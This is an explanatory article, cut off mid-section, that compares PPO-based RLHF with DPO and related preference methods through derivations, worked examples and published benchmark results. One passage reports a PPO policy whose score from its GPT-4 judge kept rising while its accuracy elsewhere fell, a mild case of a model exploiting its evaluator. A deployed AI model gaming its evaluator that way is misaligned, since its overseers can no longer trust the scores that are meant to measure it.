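# Choosing between reward-model RLHF and direct preference methods

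## How do reward-model RLHF and direct preference methods work?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model can predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and it has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers that people wrote. Imitation is limited in practice because someone has to write a good answer every time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two answers is much easier. There is also rarely one correct response when judging qualities such as tone or harmlessness. So developers collect comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one.

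Two families of methods turn those comparisons into a better model. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games and later used it to train models that summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI then applied it to general instruction-following in InstructGPT. In RLHF, developers first fit a separate model to score responses, then train the language model by trial and error to score well. The newer family skips the separate scoring model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can train the language model directly on the comparisons, with an ordinary classification loss. This method, DPO, is the best known of the direct preference methods.

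Reward-model RLHF and direct preference methods use nearly the same mathematics, though their engineering looks very different. Following a single preference comparison through both makes it easier to see where they differ.

### One preference pair

Liu and colleagues take a running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL's response is just a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4's response names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response.

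Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (Ramaphosa) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (Zuma). The label holds one bit of information, so it doesn't record how much better the chosen response was, or whether the annotator liked the correct name, the caveat or the complete sentence. A second annotator might have disagreed. To learn from such labels, both methods need an assumption that connects the labels to some underlying quality.

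The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the two rewards are equal, the probability that an annotator picks the first response is 0.5. It rises to 0.731 when the first reward is higher by 1, and to 0.953 when it is higher by 3. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks the first response.

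Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so rewards of 2 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as rewards of 102 and 101. Adding any constant to both rewards leaves the fit unchanged, and the constant can be different for every prompt. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this by shifting their scores so that the answers their labellers had written averaged zero. DPO depends on this freedom to add a constant for each prompt.

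The assumption is also strong. It puts all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it can't represent an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In its basic form, it also applies the same scale to all annotators, though Liu and colleagues stress that real annotators don't share one.

### Fitting the reward model

The first stage of reward-model RLHF estimates $r$. The developer copies the fine-tuned language model and replaces its last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. The remaining layers turn a prompt and response into a list of features (5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model). In practice developers train the entire network. Training only the new layer would be a logistic regression on the difference between two feature lists.

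The loss is the negative log-probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the labels people actually gave:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all pairs in the dataset. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa response a score of 2 and the Zuma response a score of 1. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice is $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, and the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. With equal scores, the loss would have been 0.693. If the annotator had picked the Zuma response, the loss would have been 1.313, and training would push the two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order.

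For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this and took less computation. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the language model had 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model that large could be unstable.

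### Training against the reward

The second stage trains the language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy: a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where the responses $y$ now come from the policy. The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over responses that the policy generates, of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it.

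If training raises the log-probability of the Ramaphosa response by 5 nats, the response becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm.) With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, which reduces a reward of 2 to 1.5.

Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards text that the reward model wrongly scores highly, because the model's scores are unreliable for responses very different from those it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

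Generating text means picking discrete tokens, so the developer can't simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's weights. That is why this stage uses reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and in outline it is a loop:

1. Sample. The training program draws a prompt, and the policy generates a response to it.
2. Score. The reward model gives the whole response one number, and the program subtracts the KL charge, token by token.
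3. Update. PPO raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. It also limits how far any one update can move the policy.

To determine what counts as "better than expected", PPO uses another network, the value model, to estimate the reward to come. In InstructGPT, the value model started as a copy of the reward model.

The policy never trains on the two South African responses, which affect it only through the reward model's weights. The loop needs prompts but no human labels for them, and InstructGPT's loop used about 31,000 prompts. An automatic check, such as a unit test for code, can replace the reward model as the source of the score.

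### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same objective and asks what its exact solution looks like. Fix any reward function $r$ and one prompt $x$. Write $\Delta_\pi(x,y)$ for the log ratio inside the KL penalty, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is the number of nats by which a policy $\pi$ has moved a response away from the reference model. The quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's responses, of $r(x,y) - \beta\,\Delta_\pi(x,y)$. Now define a new distribution,

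$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

in which $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. A little algebra turns the objective into

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which weights each response's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward.

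A toy example shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose the reference model can produce only our two responses, each half the time, and the Ramaphosa response has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the Ramaphosa response 73.1% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in its favor are $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1.

With a real language model nobody can use this formula directly. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many of them. But the formula also runs backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

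$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\big[\Delta_{\pi^*}(x,y_w) - \Delta_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)\big]$$

The last step is to put this difference into the reward-model loss, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, standing in for the unknown optimum:

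$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Every term in the formula can be computed, because a language model assigns a probability to any response. For each pair of responses, a training step needs four log-probabilities, since both responses are scored under both the policy and the reference model. Training requires no sampling and no separate reward model. The quantity $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)$ replaces the reward model in the formula and is known as the implicit reward.

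Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in the original experiments, and training has raised the log-probability of the Ramaphosa response in the earlier pair by 5 nats and lowered that of the Zuma response by 5.

| | Reward model | DPO policy, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen response | 2 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Score of the rejected response | 1 | 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |
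| Probability of the annotator's choice | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Loss | 0.313 | 0.313 |

Both methods minimize the same loss on the same data and differ only in how they score responses. Reward-model RLHF uses a separate network, while direct preference methods use the language model's own probabilities relative to those of the model it started from.

The scores in the two columns differ by 1.5 on both rows. If the DPO policy is the exact optimum for this reward model, that 1.5 is $\beta \log Z(x)$, the term that cancelled. It is also each response's reward minus its KL penalty: 2 minus 0.5 for Ramaphosa, and 1 plus 0.5 for Zuma, whose penalty is negative because the policy now produces that response less often than the reference model did. At the optimum this difference is the same for every response, so shifting probability from one to another gains nothing. The term does not cancel in PPO.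 Rafailov and colleagues show that leaving it out of the reinforcement-learning objective can make the updates very noisy, and a learned value model is one way to account for it.

### How far the equivalence goes

Writing the reward as a log ratio does not, in principle, rule out any reward functions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has exactly one equivalent version in this form, provided the reference model gives every response a non-zero probability. Equivalent rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt, so they predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy.

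That theorem applies to policies that can represent any distribution. Real training uses finite data and a particular network, so the two methods can produce different policies. Liu and colleagues interpret the recent theory to mean that the methods' relative merits depend on how expressive the models are, how much data there is and how wrong the Bradley-Terry assumption is.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log ratios. Shifts of +5 nats for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one give a loss of 0.313, as do shifts of +10 and 0, or −2 and −12. With −2 and −12, the chosen response has become *less* likely than it was before training. Because probabilities sum to 1, the lost probability has gone to other responses, possibly ones that no annotator ever read. PPO would sample such responses once they became common, and the reward model would score them, accurately or not.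 DPO on a fixed dataset has no step that samples and scores them.

The gradient of the DPO loss shows what each update does. For one pair it is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The sigmoid in front weights this update, and it is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and the weight is 0.5. In the worked example it has dropped to 0.269, but it would be 0.731 if the implicit rewards were swapped. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a baseline that makes the same update without this weight, and the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when" on summarisation prompts.

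### Variants

Researchers have since proposed many alterations to DPO, and three come up often.

IPO (identity preference optimisation), from Azar and colleagues, replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared error that pulls the gap between the two log ratios towards a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$ (*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, 2024). Here $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO was motivated by a concern that DPO has too little regularisation and can end in a policy that always gives the same answer. This can happen because DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so if the same response in a pair is always preferred, no finite gap minimises the loss. With $\tau = 0.1$, the IPO target is 5 nats, so the 10-nat gap in the worked example would overshoot it.

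KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) trains on individual responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. *KTO* (2024) bases the shape of its loss on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

SimPO does not use a reference model. Its reward is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token, and *SimPO* (2024) adds a margin by which the chosen response's reward must exceed the rejected one's. The advantage is that this reward ranks responses by the length-adjusted likelihood that governs generation, whereas DPO's reward often ranks them differently, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes. However, the derivation above starts from a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so it does not apply to SimPO.

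### Having a reward model and training on fresh samples

PPO-based RLHF and standard DPO differ in whether they use a separate reward model and in where their training responses come from. Discussions often conflate these two differences. PPO is an online method, meaning it trains on responses that the current policy has just generated, known as on-policy data. Standard DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs collected beforehand. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists reward modelling and sampling strategy as separate rows when it compares the methods. This separation is right, because a method can be online or offline, with or without a separate reward model.

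| | Fixed responses (offline) | Fresh responses (online) |
|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | The reward model labels a fixed set of pairs once, and DPO trains on them | PPO against the reward model |
| Without a reward model | Standard DPO on pairs that people labelled | DPO on new pairs from the current policy, which people or a prompted language model label during training |

The top-left combination is close to what Rafailov and colleagues did in their first experiment. They had a small model, GPT-2-large, write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews. In place of a reward model, they used an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier to label the more positive continuation in each pair. They then ran DPO on the resulting fixed set, so the training was offline even though a scoring model had labeled the data.

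A reward model can also be used without reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues describe methods that sample several responses from the policy, score them with a reward model, and fine-tune on the best one.

The term "online" is also ambiguous, because training can use fresh responses without fresh human judgements. In InstructGPT, most of the comparisons used responses from earlier, supervised versions of the model, and only some used responses from policies already trained with PPO. PPO kept generating new responses, but the reward model that scored them had been trained on human judgements of older ones. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and fitting a new reward model to them. A DPO user can do the same, and Xiao and colleagues cover several iterative and online variants that do.

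Offline data varies in how closely it matches what the policy would generate. In the standard version of DPO, annotators compare responses from the reference model, so the data is on-policy at the first training step and becomes off-policy only as the policy changes. In practice, people reuse public datasets. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations published by Anthropic, with responses from a language model they couldn't identify. They therefore fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses first, so that it gave such text a reasonable probability before DPO began.

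Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found PPO slightly ahead on average, whereas Rafailov and colleagues had found DPO ahead on summarisation. But PPO and offline DPO differ in both the scorer and the source of the responses, so comparing them can't by itself show which difference caused the result. Separating the two effects requires a third run, in which DPO trains on fresh pairs sampled from the current policy and labelled by the same reward model that PPO uses.

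## Which method gives the better model from the same preference data?

Given the same labelled pairs, PPO with a reward model usually does slightly better than offline DPO. In the best-controlled comparison, which Ivison and colleagues ran in 2024 on a Llama 2 model, PPO led by 0.7 points on a broad benchmark average. Other experiments have put DPO ahead, or PPO very far ahead, but most of them also varied something besides the algorithm. Scores depended much more on the preference dataset than on the algorithm.

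### The first experiments favoured DPO

In the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to produce the preference labels, so they knew the true reward and could measure how much each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model. In a sweep of 22 training runs, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of divergence. The small size of PPO's reward model, which started from GPT-2-large, doesn't fully explain the gap, because DPO also outperformed PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Both methods aim at the same optimum, so PPO with perfect scores should have been able to match DPO, and it probably fell short because it was optimising badly.

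The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against ones that people had written. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. At higher temperatures PPO got much worse, at some of them no better than the base GPT-J model, while DPO did not. When human raters compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which were not used in preference tuning, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

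Here the reward model was probably part of the problem. DPO's best win rate also beat that of best-of-N sampling, which uses a reward model but no reinforcement learning. This is only an inference, because the fine-tuned model that supplied the N samples also limits the best-of-N result. On the same summarisation data, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) found that a separate reward model ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, across three model sizes and four random seeds. So if the reward model in the original experiment was weak, a better one could have been trained on the same data.

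Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO baseline for dialogue. They tried a publicly released PPO model but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. This is a respectable result for DPO but provides little evidence about PPO.

### PPO with more careful tuning

A year later, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that PPO had performed worse because people were running it badly. They also criticised DPO on theoretical grounds, proving that every policy PPO can reach minimises the DPO loss, but so do some policies PPO cannot reach.

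The paper's example has three possible responses. The reference model produces the first two half the time each and never produces the third, and the single labelled pair prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second response has zero probability, even if the policy gives the third response 90% of the time. PPO can't produce that policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never produces. This is an extreme case, since real language models give every response some probability. But in a toy simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

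Xu and colleagues compared the methods on dialogue by training Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Rafailov and colleagues had used. With GPT-4 as judge, PPO won 42% of direct comparisons, DPO won 30%, and 28% were ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58%, the same share DPO won in the earlier human study of summaries. A separate reward model, not used in training, gave PPO's responses an average score of 0.718 and DPO's 0.611.

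The safety experiment produced a far bigger gap. SafeRLHF is a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The researchers combined these into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They then varied the starting model and the pairs.

| Training run (Llama 2 7B) | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
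|---|---|---|
| DPO from a general instruction-tuned model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO from the same model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| PPO after the same fine-tuning | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| DPO, also dropping pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO, also dropping pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |

DPO improved a lot when the starting model had already learned to write responses like those in the dataset. It improved again when the researchers removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe. Xu and colleagues use the run in the last row as DPO's entry in their main results, but its training data had no pairs with two safe responses. Those are the only pairs whose label reflects helpfulness, so the model's low helpfulness score is unsurprising. The third and fourth rows give a fairer comparison, and there PPO still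 leads by 28 percentage points on safety and 6 points on helpfulness.

The code experiments had the most dramatic results, but they are the least relevant to this question because PPO didn't learn from preference pairs. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 15.2% of test problems after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, when it had started to produce meaningless fragments of code. PPO received a reward of 10 when a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset. The result shows that DPO can go badly wrong on a fixed set of pairs, but it doesn't show that PPO learns more from the same pairs.

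Xu and colleagues also ran an iterative version of DPO on code, which samples programs from the model and uses the tests to label them. It solved only 3.2% of the CodeContests problems. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) takes this as a sign that offline data doesn't fully explain DPO's deficit, and suggests that PPO uses token-level information better. That may be right, but the iterative runs were not purely on-policy. On APPS, the other programming benchmark, the model often wrote no correct program in five tries, so the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. PPO raised the pass rate on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 44.4% for the 34-billion-parameter model, but left the 7-billion-parameter model slightly below its starting point.

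### The same labels for both methods

Ivison and colleagues designed their study to remove such differences. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an openly released fine-tune of Llama 2. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one model with DPO on the pairs, and another with PPO against a reward model fitted to exactly those pairs, using prompts from the same dataset. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs so that size would not decide the outcome. (Chatbot Arena had only 20,465.)

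They then scored every model on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The average weights the categories equally. The supervised model scored 56.8 before any preference tuning.

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | PPO lead | Coding | Safety | Reasoning | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | +4.0 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
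| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 | −0.6 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | +6.6 | −0.7 | +5.4 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +1.3 | −2.5 |

(The last four columns are PPO's score minus DPO's. Factual knowledge and instruction following differed by only 0.1 on average.)

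PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test. The lead is still small. Ivison and colleagues report a score of 62.2 for PPO on UltraFeedback in their main results and 61.7 for the same setup in an appendix, so repeating one configuration can change the score by 0.5 points.

The category means hide differences between datasets. PPO's safety lead comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers vote between two anonymous models' answers. Training on those votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, DPO's mean safety score is slightly higher. Most of PPO's reasoning lead, and much of its truthfulness deficit, come from the Nectar dataset.

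Coding is the exception, since PPO led on every dataset. The supervised model scored 45.1 on coding. The five DPO models averaged 43.5 and the five PPO models 46.4, so much of PPO's lead came from DPO making the model worse. On reasoning problems, Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to write out their working before answering, even when the prompt contained no example of it. They suggest this may explain some of the improvement.

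### Data mattered more than the algorithm

Before comparing algorithms, Ivison and colleagues trained models with DPO on 14 preference datasets, counting two ways of scoring UltraFeedback separately. Average scores ranged from 51.5 for Chatbot Arena's 2024 votes to 61.0 for the better version of UltraFeedback. This 9.5-point difference is more than ten times PPO's mean lead over DPO.

The comparison slightly overstates the importance of the data, because a range across 14 datasets will naturally exceed an average difference, and the low end of the range mostly reflects Chatbot Arena's effect on safety. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the range is 4.8 points. Even among the five datasets in the table above, though, DPO's average varies by 6.3 points, while PPO's lead over DPO is never more than 1.2 points.

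The best datasets were synthetic, with responses written and judged by language models. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave each response an overall score and separate scores for different aspects. Ranking the responses by the mean of the separate scores instead of the overall score raised DPO's average from 60.3 to 61.0. A developer could therefore gain as much by relabelling the same responses as by switching from DPO to PPO. Dataset size mattered less, as HelpSteer, which also has per-aspect labels, scored 58.0 with 9,270 pairs, while HH-RLHF scored 58.1 with 158,530.

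Ivison and colleagues also divided UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the responses. Training on the strong models' responses gave an average score of 57.3, compared with 58.1 for the middling models and 57.5 for the weak ones. Ivison and colleagues conclude that the preference judgements matter more than the quality of the text. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes instead that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. That would predict the highest score for the strong models' responses, which had the lowest, but the three scores are close enough that the order could be due to noise.

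### A bigger reward model helped less than expected

With PPO, a developer can also improve the reward model. Ivison and colleagues tried increasing its size from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters and training it on a broader mix of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets. They tested each reward model directly, on RewardBench (a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses) and by best-of-16 sampling, then used each one to train the 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO.

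| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the worst policy of the four. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback was the only one to improve on the original, by 0.6 points, and most of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

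Since PPO needs no labelled responses to its prompts, a developer can also choose prompts that suit a particular task. Running PPO on prompts from GSM8K's training set, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, raised accuracy on the test set from 46% to 62%. This worked only with a strong reward model. The 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model gave worse results on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's own. Adding maths and coding prompts to the general mix slightly lowered the best policy's average, from 62.8 to 62.4.

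The mixed prompts did much more harm on Llama 3. Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the Tülu 2 data, which gave an average score of 61.3. DPO raised it to 64.1, and PPO raised it to 64.9 with an 8B reward model and 65.8 with a 70B one. When they used the mixed prompts with the 70B reward model, the average fell to 58.9, below the starting 61.3, and the reasoning score was 40.6, compared with 60.8 with the ordinary prompts. They mention this only as a case of mixed prompts "not improving performance" and don't explain it. They had kept their Llama 2 settings unchanged, which may have contributed.

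One sentence in the paper states that DPO performed better than PPO on Llama 3. The paper's results show the reverse, so the sentence is most likely a mistake.

### Newer models

Recent reviews still rely on these experiments from 2024. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (October 2026), a tutorial, cites Xu and colleagues' 42–30 result as its evidence for PPO over DPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, credits Ivison and colleagues with showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good. Their results don't support that, because PPO's lead was as large on UltraFeedback, their best dataset, as on any other. The survey also compares an 8% gain from better data with a 2.5% gain from PPO, but the two figures measure different things. The first is an improvement over the supervised model in the best categories, and the second is PPO's largest lead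 over DPO in maths.

There is less evidence from newer models, and it is mixed. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) includes experiments on HH-RLHF with Qwen and Gemma models. Some runs used DPO, and others, labelled "direct reward", trained the policy on a reward score. The figures below are win rates against each family's original instruction-tuned model, excluding ties.

| Starting point | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, direct reward | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, direct reward |
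|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction-tuned model | 46.9% | 72.4% | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 73.8% | 54.2% | 75.9% |

Training on the reward did better than DPO in three of four cases, usually by more than 20 points, and DPO did better by 8 points in the other. Each method was compared with a common opponent rather than with the other method, so these figures are weaker evidence than Ivison and colleagues' matched runs.

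DPO's one win depended heavily on its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning alone had brought Qwen to 79.0%, and DPO added 3 points. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' results on SafeRLHF, where DPO did much better when it started from a model trained to imitate responses from the dataset.

Two other studies look at how the choice of data affects DPO on newer models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five public preference datasets on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but does not compare algorithms. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), changing the DPO dataset barely affected Llama 3, whose average score from one reward model stayed between 0.067 and 0.071. Ivison and colleagues found a large data effect, but they used a much broader measure. An average reward on one set of dialogue prompts would not show a loss of coding ability, for instance. *Aligning to What?* also tested RLOO,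 a reinforcement-learning method, but used an external reward model that was also one of the study's two evaluators, so the results can't show which method gets more from the same pairs.

Taken together, the newer results give no reason to think that PPO's lead has vanished, and no reliable estimate of its present size.

### What the comparisons leave confounded

Tuning effort can reverse a result. On introductory APPS problems, Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO reached a pass rate of 18.0%, far below the supervised model's 38.6% and below iterative DPO's 34.2%. Three changes rescued it:

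- Rescaling the advantages (the estimates of how much better than expected each response did) within every batch brought it to 38.1%.
- A larger batch brought it to 42.3%.
- Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy brought it to 44.4%.

In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues recommend batches of at least 512 sequences. A researcher who tested only the first version of PPO would have reported that it lost to iterative DPO, but rescaling the advantages alone put PPO ahead. On dialogue, however, the first version of PPO already beat DPO, 0.706 to 0.611, and the same three changes added only 0.012.

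DPO has been under-tuned too. Rafailov and colleagues write that they barely tuned its $\beta$ for summarisation. Ivison and colleagues tuned the two methods more evenly, trying three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates for DPO, and four KL weights and several batch sizes for PPO. They ran these pilots on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so the settings they chose may suit the other three datasets less well.

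Changing the reference model during training lets the policy move further from its starting point for the same KL penalty. The film-review experiment compared the methods at equal KL divergence, but the later benchmarks did not, so some of a method's lead on them could come from its policy having moved further.

PPO also trains on more text, because it keeps generating new responses. Running DPO on fresh pairs labelled by PPO's reward model would isolate this effect, and Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO on HH-RLHF comes close to that. It scored 0.678, against 0.611 for offline DPO and 0.718 for PPO, so fresh samples closed a little over 60% of the gap. They closed less of it with GPT-4 as judge, where PPO's margin in wins was 12 percentage points over offline DPO and 8 over iterative DPO.

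On SafeRLHF, iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, with 99.9% of its responses safe after four rounds, but its helpfulness score was −2.96, compared with 1.69 for PPO.

Finally, the result can depend on the judge and its prompt. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When they asked it only which summary was better, PPO came out ahead, with DPO winning 47% of comparisons. When they also asked which was more concise, DPO won 54% on the same summaries. Human raters preferred DPO in 58% of comparisons.

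Reward models have a related problem when the same model supplies their training labels and judges the benchmark. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels and also judges AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark on which Ivison and colleagues found PPO ahead by 3.4 points on average. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length but not for this overlap. When Ivison and colleagues trained their best PPO model for three passes through the prompts instead of one, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but its GSM8K accuracy peaked after the first pass and then fell. Its score on IFEval, which checks mechanically whether a response obeys instructions such as a minimum word count, peaked halfway through the first pass.

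## Why does a separate reward model often rank responses better?

A reward model usually ranks unseen responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, even when both are trained from the same language model on the same preference pairs. Some researchers argue that this is because judging a response is simpler to learn than writing one. Others argue that the implicit reward depends too much on the exact words of a response. The evidence for the second explanation of ranking accuracy is stronger, but the difficulty of writing may still help explain why the policies trained with the two methods differ in quality.

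### Why the gap is surprising

The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that fitting a reward model to preference pairs can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any. Sampling fresh responses from the policy adds none either, because the reward model, not a person, labels them.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that under ideal conditions the detour through a reward model changes nothing. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly those scoring functions that are the log-probabilities of some policy the developer could train. Then the argument has three steps:

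1. The reward model and the direct method minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same best function, $\hat r$.
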